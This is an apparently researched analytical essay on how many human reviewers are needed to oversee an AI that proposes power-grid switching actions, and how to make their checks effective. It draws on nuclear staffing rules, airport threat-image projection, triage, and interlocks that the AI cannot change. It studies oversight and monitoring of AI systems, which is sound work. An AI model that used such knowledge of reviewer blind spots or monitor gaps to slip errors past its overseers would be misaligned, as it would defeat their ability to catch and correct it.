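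NERC's PER-003 standard requires companies that operate the transmission grid in North America to fill their real-time operating positions with certified people, but it does not set a staffing number. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. An auditor compares the shift schedule with the list of certificate holders.

PER-003 lets a person without a certificate carry out reliability tasks if a certified operator at the same position supervises them directly. The operator keeps ultimate responsibility. An AI that proposes switching actions resembles such a trainee. But a human trainee works at a human pace and can explain their thinking to the supervisor, while an operator responsible for an AI has 20 decisions an hour to supervise and may have no reliable way to question it.

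A certificate shows that an operator understands the grid, but she may not know the weaknesses of a particular AI model or have enough time to review its proposals. A company could assign one certified operator to review any number of proposals and still comply.

### Part 53: staffing that follows from the design

In March 2026 the NRC extended the reasoning behind task analysis in a new set of licensing rules called Part 53. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), Part 53 lets every applicant base its crew on analysis, whereas under the older rules a small plant with several reactors needed an exemption to use a crew other than the prescribed one. The effective date is 29 April (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, 2026), and developers can choose Part 53 or stay with the older rules (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*,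 2026).

The general reason, according to NRC chairman Ho Nieh in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), is that the old rules date from a time when engineers knew less about reactors and had weaker tools for analysing their safety. For staffing, this means the number of operators should depend on what people need to do to keep the reactor safe.

eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) therefore requires an applicant to begin by assigning each safety function to people, automation, or features of the plant itself. This assignment places the plant in one of two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without human help, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

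To be self-reliant, a plant must meet all five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

1. It meets the safety limits without "credited" human action, meaning action that the safety analysis counts on.
2. The risk assessment reaches the same result for the other events it covers.
3. No function required for safety depends on credited human action.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need for manual operation.
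5. The back-up layers of protection do not need any important human action to be adequate.

A company with an interaction-dependent plant must explain why the number, positions and qualifications of the staff it proposes are sufficient in every mode of operation, and support the explanation with human factors analysis. The NRC must approve this staffing plan, and the company must then follow it.

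A self-reliant plant can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't apply to the NRC individually. Anyone who holds the job and completes the approved training and examinations is licensed under the rule itself, and the company reports their names once a year. The NRC sets no specific medical standard for them. The NRC estimates that this arrangement saves a plant about $2 million.

The plant must still have enough generally licensed operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that somebody is always responsible. They must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they work. In an emergency, the company may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but only if one of these operators approves first, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026).

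Part 53 also loosens an older form of prior approval. Under the earlier rules, staff could use equipment that indirectly affects a reactor's power only with an operator's "knowledge and consent". Under the new rules, a licensed operator must be monitoring plant conditions at the time. This requirement does not apply when a plant adjusts its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as grid demand. The NRC still requires a reviewer that can refuse an unsafe demand immediately, but it accepts an automated control system or protection system in place of an operator.

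#### The objections

Industry commenters thought the NRC had not gone far enough. Hybrid Power Technologies, an energy company, complained that the rule was preoccupied with operators although new reactors would be highly automated. The NRC replied that the deciding factor is whether safety relies on the operator, however autonomous the plant may be. This is the central point of the rule, since a plant that normally runs itself can still depend on a person when something breaks.

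Another commenter, Tom Gurdziel, wanted "digital software/controls" added to the features that can protect a plant against human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust protection, such as inherent physical characteristics or specially engineered safeguards. But elsewhere in the document it allows applicants to meet the criteria through automation. Software can therefore contribute, but an applicant has to show that it is robust enough.

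The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to count a plant as self-reliant if it needed no human action for a fixed period, such as 72 hours. It argued that few plants could meet a test with no time limit. The NRC called a prescribed limit arbitrary, because 72 hours might be too short for one design and needlessly long for another. A plant must instead reach a defined safe end state without credited human action.

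Romney Duffey, who commented as an individual, raised a more basic doubt about the analysis. He asked how anyone could decide how much back-up protection is enough when risk assessments have limits and their lists of scenarios are incomplete. The NRC answered that it would judge each application separately, which does not resolve the problem. If the analysis omits an event, nobody has asked whether that event needs an operator, and a plant might qualify as self-reliant because of the omission.

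The NRC requires a modest safeguard for cases where the analysis is wrong. Every plant must make an engineer available to its operators for situations that neither procedures nor training cover. The engineer may be off site but must have a technical degree or professional engineer's licence. The NRC rejected a request to drop that requirement.

New York's state energy authority, NYSERDA, by contrast, wanted generally licensed operators to meet medical standards similar to those for other reactor operators. It also warned that a separate staffing plan for each plant would be harder for the public to understand than one table. The NRC replied that these operators have minimal effect on safety and that the plans will be public. NYSERDA's second point still has some force, because anyone can check a roster against a table, but few people outside the industry can check a human factors analysis.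 The company that writes the analysis also saves money if it supports a small crew.

### The methods applied to AI reviewers

The methods give very different results for the example control room:

| Method | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Two reviewers on every shift | Whether two are enough in a storm |
| Ratio, at China's one to three | One reviewer for three AI systems | How many proposals each AI makes |
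| Task analysis with simulator tests | Two reviewers normally and six in a storm, if trials confirm the four-minute review | Events that nobody included in the trials |
| HSE assessment | Unacceptable until reviewers can see the permits | The number of reviewers |
| Workload measurement | One reviewer has too much to do | The legal limit, and changes between annual reviews |
| Qualification | Every approver has a certificate | The number of reviewers and the time they have |
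| Part 53 | Depends on whether safety relies on the reviewer | Hazards missing from the analysis |

Setting a ratio of reviewers to AI systems works worst. Three AI systems like the one in the example would make 60 proposals an hour, giving a single reviewer four hours of work every hour. A regulator could fix this by counting proposals instead of systems. At four minutes each and 70% utilisation, one reviewer can handle about ten proposals an hour. But to choose that number, the regulator has to know how long a proper review takes, so it is in effect regulating workload.

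A fixed minimum of two reviewers is also ambiguous. It could mean that two reviewers share the queue and each proposal gets one review, or that both review every proposal, as the EU requires for remote biometric identification. Reviewing every proposal twice doubles the work to 160 minutes an hour, so the room needs four reviewers on duty (160 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.7 = 3.8).

Part 53 raises the question of which accidents the reviewer has to prevent. The other methods can be used without answering it. If the operator's approval were the only protection against a wrong proposal for a crew on line 7, the grid company would have to justify its staffing in detail. If a physical lock keeps the breaker open while the crew works, the crew's safety no longer depends on the operator noticing the permit. She may still be needed for other hazards, such as overloads, but the company can plan her work around those.

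The comparison is limited because Part 53 concerns what happens after something has gone wrong in a reactor, while the AI in the control room creates new hazards during ordinary operation by proposing wrong actions. For a grid, the fourth criterion would have to cover the AI's errors as well as human ones, so a lock that the AI can open would not meet it.

### A draft rule for AI reviewers

No regulator has adopted the following draft. It is an inference from the methods above, and its numbers are starting points that a regulator would have to test. Before counting reviewers, the company would list the hazards for which a reviewer is the only protection. It would then have four duties:

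1. Measure the workload. The company counts proposals in each hour of the day, times the reviews, and keeps review work below 70% of each reviewer's time on duty, unless its own tests support another ceiling.
2. Plan for a surge. The company defines a case at least as severe as its worst recorded hour. It shows that enough reviewers will be at work before waiting proposals become dangerous, or that the AI can safely propose less.
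3. Test detection. At both normal and surge pace, the company measures the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch and the share of correct ones that they refuse, with separate results for each dangerous kind of error.
4. Reassess after changes. The company repeats the measurements when the AI model, its data or the reviewers' display changes, when the proposal rate rises by more than a fifth, and at least once a year.

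With two reviewers, the example control room would meet the first duty at 67%. It would fail the second unless it could quickly bring in four more people or reduce the number of proposals.

The third duty has the largest consequences. With two 12-hour shifts a day, the AI makes about 175,000 proposals a year. If one in 1,000 would put voltage on a line where a crew is working, reviewers face 175 of these a year. If they catch 70%, 53 go ahead. To let no more than one through, they would have to catch 99.4%, far above any detection rate in the experiments on human review. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require reviewers to catch more than 500 test errors without a miss. A company that did this calculation would have to install locks instead of hiring more reviewers.

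For less dangerous errors, the test could support an ordinary staffing decision. If reviewers catch 80% of overload errors at ten proposals an hour and 50% at 20, the regulator and the company can see how many more errors reviewers would catch if the company added another reviewer. Existing rules don't produce this information because they use the number of people, their workload or their certificates as a proxy for whether they catch mistakes. To run the test, the company would have to plant errors, as experimenters do.

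The fourth duty has precedents. Under Part 53, a company with a self-reliant plant must ensure the plant still meets the criteria after a change, and pipeline companies must involve their controllers in planning changes. Reassessment needs to be tied more closely to changes in AI, because a supplier can replace the model overnight without any visible change in the control room. Until the new tests are complete, the company could keep the old version in service or let the new one propose only actions that are easy to reverse.

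A small utility might find all this too expensive. Suppliers could share part of the cost by testing common kinds of error once for many customers, but they could not test a particular company's permits, displays or night shifts. Companies would also be tempted to make the test easy. A company that writes the test errors, chooses the surge and reports the results itself is in much the same position as the 110 nuclear licensees who all found their own staffing adequate. Someone outside the company should therefore choose at least some of the errors.

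## Ways to make review catch more errors

Airports mix fake threats into real baggage screening and measure how many the screeners catch. A control room could use the same method to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, then test whether changes to its displays, procedures or training improve the rate.

### False threats at the airport

Airport screeners look at X-ray images to decide which bags need a search. Real bombs almost never appear, and people often miss what they rarely see. Threat image projection (TIP) software makes threats appear more often by adding a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, a message shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she checks the bag again without it. A message also appears if she misses a projection.

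The idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prohibits anything that would warn the screener that a false image is coming. It also requires the system to keep each person's results for at least 12 months and the authorities to check regularly that the images are realistic. The January 2023 version on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, also requires every screener to be evaluated every six months, and the evaluation must guide further training.

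The largest test of the method covers about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first impression, but decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

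Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores on planted images did better in the covert tests. But they found only 79% of the real items on average, less than their scores on planted images suggested. Planted-image scores are therefore more useful for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will find.

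Part of the gap may come from false images that look fake, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports such flaws in 24% of images. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports them in about one in six images in a test with 83 screeners, and estimates that removing the flaws would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

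The evidence that TIP measures detection is stronger than the evidence that it improves detection. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but that may be only because the screeners came to recognise the images.

### Planting errors in a control room

If 2% of the proposals in the example control room were planted errors, there would be about five per 12-hour shift, adding roughly 20 minutes of review. Over a year the operators would see about 3,500, enough to measure the room's overall detection rate to within two percentage points. Each of the ten operators would see about 175 in six months. By the airport's figures, that is enough to form a first impression of an operator but too few to justify disciplining her.

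Planting errors would raise the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 3%, which should itself make the operator more alert. The measured rate at which the operator catches errors would then hold only while the planting continues.

Missing a planted image of a knife harms nobody, but approving a planted switching proposal could, because the approval button normally operates real equipment. The company would have to keep planted proposals from reaching the breakers, and a fault in that safeguard could put voltage on a line. Even if the safeguard works, a test can cause trouble if the operator asks a power plant to reduce its output before she learns that the problem was invented. The company should also stop planting proposals during storms, when operators have no attention to spare, although that is when it most needs to know the detection rate.

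A simulator can safely test how operators review proposals during a storm, but they know they are being tested. Another option is a shadow queue, in which an off-duty operator reviews copies of real proposals, some with errors added, on a console with no connection to the grid. This is also safe, but it takes a lot of operator time. If 2% of the copies contain errors, an operator has to review 5,000 copies to see 100 errors, which takes 333 hours at four minutes each. Adding errors to 20% of the copies cuts this to 33 hours, but errors are then far more common than in real work.

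People change how readily they reject things when errors become more or less common. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a study of airport screeners, varied how common threats were and found that the screeners' threshold for rejecting a bag moved. It also found that the usual sensitivity measure, d′, was less valid than one that lets suspicion vary more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. Suppose an operator catches 90% of errors and refuses 19% of correct proposals in a shadow queue with many errors. If she goes back to refusing 5% of correct proposals in normal work, d′ predicts that she will catch 70% of errors, and the alternative measure predicts 79%. A company could use the shadow queue to compare two displays, and plant errors in live work only to measure the catch rate it reports to the regulator.

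An outside party would also need to check the planted errors, as already happens in UK baggage screening. QinetiQ, an outside firm, creates the threat items and reviews the resulting images for the aviation regulator, according to its own *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Operators can't simply copy the AI's answer if they have to decide before seeing it. Psychologists call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation right away. People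 liked the most effective designs least, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

A smaller 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues was less encouraging. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to have made them more reluctant to accept advice rather than better at spotting errors. That reluctance would also be consistent with the air traffic controllers' rejection of a quarter of their own disguised solutions, since two sound answers to the same problem can differ.

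The number of extra staff needed depends on how much the operator must decide. If working out her own switching plan takes eight minutes and a review takes four, the room needs four reviewers on duty instead of two. Requiring her to answer one question before the proposal appears, such as "Is anyone working on line 7?", would take less staff time. She would have to open the permit system to answer.

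### Evidence that does not come from the AI

The control room could also show the crews' permits, independent meter readings and a simulated result beside each proposal. This is probably the most promising change to the screen, because the programmers who had evidence exposing a hidden defect usually fixed it.

An automatic power-flow calculation could also save time. If it cuts each review from four minutes to three, the room still needs two reviewers, but they spend half their time on review instead of two thirds. The main expense is connecting systems built by different suppliers and keeping them connected.

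The simulation must not start from the AI's own assumptions about the grid, or it will repeat any mistake the AI makes about which breakers are open. A green "simulation passed" tick would then make the wrong proposal more convincing. Showing the breaker's measured state next to the state the AI assumed would let the operator compare the two.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Trials of using explanations to help reviewers catch AI errors have mostly been disappointing. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI raised this by about three percentage points without explanations and four with them. An AI that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by about 11 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. The explanations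 highlighted areas of the chest X-ray, and some of these had nothing to do with the disease, which might have alerted a careful reader.

Those highlighted images are a fairly crude form of explanation, and newer systems can give reasons in sentences. But the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found no significant benefit on average from explanations or confidence scores. In a 2024 review, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer, and that most don't. A path drawn through a maze does, because anyone can follow it to the exit.

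The explanation "this action will improve grid stability" gives the operator nothing to check. "Line 6 will fall from 98% to 81% of its limit" is more useful because she can run the calculation herself. "The maintenance schedule lists line 7 as finished" also helps, because it shows her that the AI relied on the schedule and may not have seen the permits. However, if reading the explanation adds a minute to each review, the control room needs a third reviewer.

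A confidence score would probably not help in the line 7 case, because everything in the AI's data supports the proposal and the score would be high. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, such as what the permits show in this case.

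### Sending fewer proposals to people

Triage sends a minority of proposals to a person and lets the AI carry out the rest without prior approval, so reviewers can spend longer on each proposal they see. If the software selects one proposal in ten, for example, and that tenth contains 80% of the errors, reviewers have no chance to catch the other 20% before the AI acts.

| | All proposals reviewed | One in ten reviewed |
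|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed per hour | 20 | 2 |
| Time per review | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Review work per hour | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Share of reviewed proposals that are wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Wrong proposals per shift that nobody sees | 0 | 0.48 |
| Wrong proposals that pass per shift if reviewers catch 70% of those they see | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| The same at 90% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The same at 100% | 0 | 0.48 |

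A fifth of the errors, about 350 a year, go ahead without review. To match the result of checking every proposal and catching 70% of errors, the reviewer must catch at least 87.5% of the errors she sees. She may be able to do this, because twenty minutes gives her time to open the permit system, call the substation and test other plans. She would also refuse only about one correct proposal per shift instead of 12.

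One reviewer could handle 40 minutes of work an hour, but proposals would queue. If each review takes 20 minutes on average, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of 40 minutes. A second reviewer cuts the wait to two and a half minutes, but then triage no longer reduces staffing. With ten-minute reviews, one reviewer is enough and the average wait is five minutes. In Lijo's model, she would catch 95% of the errors in the proposals she reviews, and 0.58 errors would get through per shift, slightly fewer than in the original arrangement with twice the staff.

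All of this depends on the 80% figure, which the company can check only by reviewing some of the proposals that nobody would otherwise see. About one in 450 of those is wrong, so finding ten errors would mean reviewing about 4,500 proposals, or 300 hours of work. Reviewing a random 5% of them would take 43 minutes a shift, and it would take almost seven months to find ten errors.

The selection rule matters as much as the numbers. If the software sends only proposals with low confidence scores to a person, nobody reviews a high-confidence mistake like the one on line 7. The company could instead select proposals by their consequences. It could send every action that energises a line to a person, whatever the confidence score, and let the AI make small, reversible adjustments alone.

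A Swedish breast screening trial of about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared in 2023, offers some support for triage. In one group, AI scores decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. That group had 44% fewer readings and at least as many detected cancers. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which is much safer than letting nine in ten proposals through without review.

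EU airport security rules on EUR-Lex already allow "auto clear software" to pass simple X-ray images without showing them to a screener. The software must not clear images that contain planted threats, so screeners see every one. The planted threats therefore test the screeners fairly, but they don't show which real threats the software would clear. A control room that uses software to triage what people review would need a second set of planted errors, which the software is allowed to filter out, to test the people and the software together.

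### A second reviewer with different information

In the earlier example, where a fifth of the wrong proposals conflict with a permit that the screen doesn't show, two reviewers who share that screen still miss 21% of errors.

The company could instead give the second reviewer only the permits and the number of the line the AI proposes to energise. If she catches seven in eight permit conflicts and nothing else, and the first reviewer catches seven in eight of the other errors, together they miss 12.5% of errors, or 0.3 per shift. If the permit check takes one minute, the room needs three people on duty, whereas two full reviews would need four. The narrower check also catches more errors than two full reviews, as long as the permits are up to date and the two reviewers don't see each other's answers.

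### AI that checks AI

Software could do the second check on every proposal within seconds. It needs no rest, but it may share the first AI's blind spots.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI configurations review the papers. The best configuration caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using different systems helped. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

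Between them, the 11 caught 93 of the 100 errors. Their individual miss rates imply that they would almost certainly have caught all 100 if they had missed errors independently. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. The permit missing from the switching AI's data is also an omission, and a second AI that reads the same data is unlikely to notice it.

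The test has limits. Another AI scored the answers, with only spot checks by a person. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and the study did not measure how many of the others were false alarms. In a control room, each false alarm would take up several minutes of an operator's time.

The best system checks a paper for about 30 cents, and a program with direct access to the permits would cost even less. It might not need AI, since comparing an equipment number with a list of open permits is a simple lookup. But operators may stop looking for errors in proposals the checker has passed, as the air traffic controllers did when their conflict warning failed. The company would have to test for this by planting errors that the checker misses and seeing whether the operator catches them.

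### Training and rotation

EU rules require baggage screeners who don't train through planted images on the job to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. The same requirement would take the control room's ten employees a total of 120 hours a year, less than 1% of their working time. It would be sensible to build the sessions around errors they had missed, as some airports do.

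Training usually shows people examples of what to find, but the next error may be of a new kind. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices instead learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items, and could then search simulated bags effectively by ruling those items out. An operator who knows what normal proposals look like might notice a strange one in the same way, though she would still miss the line 7 error because it looks normal.

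Evidence for rotation is mixed. EU screeners must normally stop reviewing images after 20 minutes and do something else for at least ten. *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also sells screening software, describes a test at Oslo Airport of whether these breaks help. Screeners who worked for an hour without a break found as many threats as those who had breaks, though they felt more stressed. The screeners knew it was a test and did it only once. CASRA also cites a study of real checkpoints in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

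*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved as a session went on, and suggests that this is partly because they could look at each image for as long as they needed. Switching proposals also stay on the screen until someone answers. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes much of the evidence on breaks for air traffic controllers as apparently contradictory.

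The 20-minute rule would leave the control room's two reviewers with no spare time. If each spends a third of every hour away from the queue, together they have exactly the 80 minutes an hour that the work takes, so proposals would pile up. A third reviewer would solve this. Before hiring one, the company could check its own planted-error results to see whether detection falls during a shift. Other duties away from the queue may also be worthwhile because an operator who regularly plans switching by hand keeps the skill she needs when she rejects a proposal.

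### Auditing rejections as well as approvals

If a company rewards reviewers only for detection, they will reject too much. Buser and colleagues could not tell from their airport data whether this happened, because they had no false-alarm rate for the screeners. The system gave only total counts, and many rejected bags had broken other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

Counting rejections has the same limits as counting approvals, so an auditor has to find out which rejections were right.

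Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of oversight "synergy", which means intervening when the AI is wrong and relying on it when it works well. An audit of that needs several measures:

| Measure | How to get it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for each type of error | Planted errors | Reviewers catch overloads but miss permit conflicts |
| False rejection rate | A second check of rejected proposals | Reviewers refuse good proposals to be safe |
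| Errors among approved proposals | A second check of a random sample, plus incident reports | Planted errors are easier than real ones |
| Correct reason for rejection | The reviewer's note, compared with the actual fault | Reviewers are right by luck |
| Review time and number waiting | The approval log | Reviewers rush when the queue is long |

The auditor should receive rejected and approved proposals mixed together, without the operator's decisions and with only the information available at the time. Otherwise she may judge a sensible rejection by what happened afterward. Checking every rejection and 5% of approvals at four minutes each would take about 100 minutes per shift, or 14% of one person's time.

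The company also has to act on the results without discouraging reviewers from rejecting AI decisions. If it asks for a written reason for each rejection, it should also ask for one for a sample of approvals.

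## Where human approval cannot protect

Better displays, training and audits do not help a reviewer who has no time to act. When lightning causes a short circuit on a power line, protective relays typically detect it and open the circuit breakers within about a tenth of a second. The four-minute review in the example control room takes 2,400 times as long. Even an operator who only had to press a button when an alarm sounded would be too slow.

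Human approval also fails to protect when waiting for it causes the damage, and it may fail when the reviewer can check the AI's work only by redoing it.

### Time available and time needed

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide when a plant may rely on a person. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gives criteria for deciding whether an operator may take a safety action or it must be automated. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these criteria as simple timing rules with cautious margins, meant for early design. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time that manual actions need.

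ANSI/ANS-58.8 also limits the harm one mistake may cause. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), an operator may perform safety actions only if a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant past its design requirements for an accident. An approval button that can put voltage on a line under repair would fail a similar test, however much time the operator had, because one wrong click can kill someone.

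NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) compares the time available for an action with the time needed. The time available runs from the first cue that somebody must act until harm occurs if nobody does. The time needed covers diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, carrying out the action and checking that it worked. An action is "feasible" if a crew can complete it in time, even if only once in three attempts, and "reliable" only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions.

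A panel of experts suggested that the time available should be twice what a crew takes in a demonstration, to allow for locked doors, smoke and slower crews. The NRC does not require this margin, and its guidance concerns work outside the control room after a fire, but the margin is still a useful first test for a switching approval.

Suppose a line is overloaded and can carry the excess for 15 minutes, and the AI immediately proposes three switching steps to relieve it. Review takes four minutes. ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows at least one minute for each manipulation, according to an industry white paper that the regulator's staff annotated (NRC (2008)), so the switching takes another three. With two reviewers on duty and 20 proposals an hour, the result depends on how long this one waits:

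| Treatment of the urgent proposal | Average wait | Average time needed | Twice that time | Within 15 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed in order of arrival | 3.2 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 20.4 minutes | No |
| Moved to the front of the queue | 1.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 16.1 minutes | Narrowly not |
| Interrupts a review in progress | None | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | Yes |

The first row is worse than its averages suggest, because about one proposal in seven would wait more than eight minutes and miss the 15-minute limit even with no safety margin. Approval can work here if urgent proposals interrupt other reviews, but only for one or two at a time. When three lines overload together, the third proposal has to wait for a reviewer to finish.

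Four minutes may also be too short in an emergency. The white paper assumed that operators would need almost no time for diagnosis once two separate alarms sounded. NRC staff called that unrealistic because a cascade of alarms would slow the operators down.

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a similar problem. In 1996 its owner changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water, and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to do it after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis left out plausible operator errors. A grid company would make the same mistake if it timed its reviewers only when everything else was working.

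No official number of minutes determines which actions people may take and which must be automatic. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee recommended against using the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 to decide this, because the committee could not review the standard's technical basis. The NRC has been firmer about existing automatic protection, and its 1997 notice repeats its guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

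### When waiting does the damage

On 8 September 2011, a major transmission line in Arizona went out of service. Within 11 minutes, a chain of further failures had cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. No AI was involved. Federal investigators and NERC found that the relays on some overloaded transformers were set so close to the transformers' emergency limits that they disconnected the transformers before operators had time to reduce the load. A seven-minute approval would have taken up most of the 11 minutes.

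A company can compare the harm from waiting with the harm that review prevents. In the example, 1% of proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those, so she stops a wrong action in 0.7% of cases. Ignoring the good proposals she rejects, requiring her approval is worthwhile only if the average harm from delay is less than 0.7% of the harm from a wrong action.

A routine proposal easily passes this test because waiting a few minutes does almost no harm. A proposal for the overloaded line fails if it has to wait in the ordinary queue. One in seven such proposals would miss the deadline, and if a missed deadline were as harmful as a wrong action, approval would do 20 times as much harm as it prevented. The true figure is probably lower because a relay would usually disconnect the line before it was badly damaged, though disconnecting it shifts its load onto other lines.

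Waiting for approval can also leave a system open to attack, because attackers can use a flaw while its patch sits in the queue. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2026 that security patches must quickly reach the financial system and the energy and telecoms networks it depends on (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). But rushing updates is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Installing a patch on a few machines first would limit the damage from a bad one without delaying a good one for long.

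### Can people save the work and still check it?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for many tasks people cannot have both the labour savings of AI and meaningful human review. Their preprint makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. It is about general-purpose AI in policing, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt almost any task described in words.

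Some argue that human review works for narrow tools. A face-matching program, for example, produces a score, and an officer can weigh it against what she knows about the case without redoing the match. A general-purpose model may instead write the analysis itself, such as a summary of a case file. The officer can't tell what the summary omits without reading the file, and if she reads it, the AI has saved her little time.

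This assumes that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, which isn't true for power flows. Thirty breakers, each open or closed, can be combined in more than a billion ways, but testing one proposed combination takes only one set of calculations. If the operator needs eight minutes to devise a plan and four to review the AI's, using the AI still saves the operator half the time. Relins and Birks would probably accept this case, because a program that only optimises switching is a narrow tool.

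Their argument is stronger when the proposal depends on something the simulation assumes. Suppose the control room uses a language model to read maintenance notes, and it reports that work on line 7 has finished. The plan will pass the power-flow calculation, but if the report is wrong, it may kill someone still working on the line. To check the report, the operator has to read the notes. Similarly, checking whether CAISO's outage tool, Genie, selected the right documents requires reading the ones it left out. Relins and Birks would class a whole system as general-purpose if any step uses such a model, because errors in that step carry through to the result.

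For switching, the argument holds for only some parts of a proposal. Line loads can be calculated and breaker positions measured. A list of open permits takes seconds to search, which is a good reason to use it instead of a summary of the notes. Relins and Birks similarly recommend a narrow tool wherever one can do the job.

### What can do the protecting instead

People still make decisions when an engineered safeguard replaces approval, but they make many of them earlier.

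| Safeguard | What people decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock or separate safety system | Which conditions block an action, and who may bypass the block | During design, and before any bypass |
| Range of actions approved in advance | What the AI may do alone, and within what limits | Before use and after changes to the grid; during operation for anything outside the range |
| Automatic return to a safe state | Which state is safe, and whether to restart the AI | Beforehand, and after each stop |
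| Reversible or staged actions | The size of each step, and which results should stop the sequence | Beforehand, and whenever a sequence stops |
| Manual fallback | Which work comes first, and then every action | Priorities beforehand; actions while the AI is unavailable |

#### Interlocks and separate safety systems

An interlock makes an action impossible while a certain condition holds. On line 7, it could keep the breaker open whenever the line's earthing switch is closed, and the crew could add its own padlock. The AI must not be able to change the interlock's settings or supply the data the interlock relies on.

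For a 1982 estimate in *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands and that operators under high stress fail about once in 100. The example control room's AI makes about 175 proposals a year that would energise a line with a crew on it. At those rates, automatic protection would let one through about every 57 years, while operators would let through nearly two a year. These numbers show a plausible gap in reliability but are not a forecast for a grid, because the NRC's assumptions concerned reactors and it described the uncertainties in its analysis as very large.

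Interlocks protect only against the hazards their designers thought of. For example, an interlock wired to the earthing switch would not detect temporary earthing clamps that a crew had attached by hand.

#### Ranges and stages

Engineers could approve a range of actions in advance instead of approving each one. For example, the AI might be allowed to shift up to 20 megawatts between two lines as long as both stay below 80% of their limits. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator on AI that takes actions by itself, describes a payroll system that works this way. Before each monthly run, a human resources director sets a ceiling on the total payment and specifies which employee records the AI may use. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The example is a supplier's case study of its own system.

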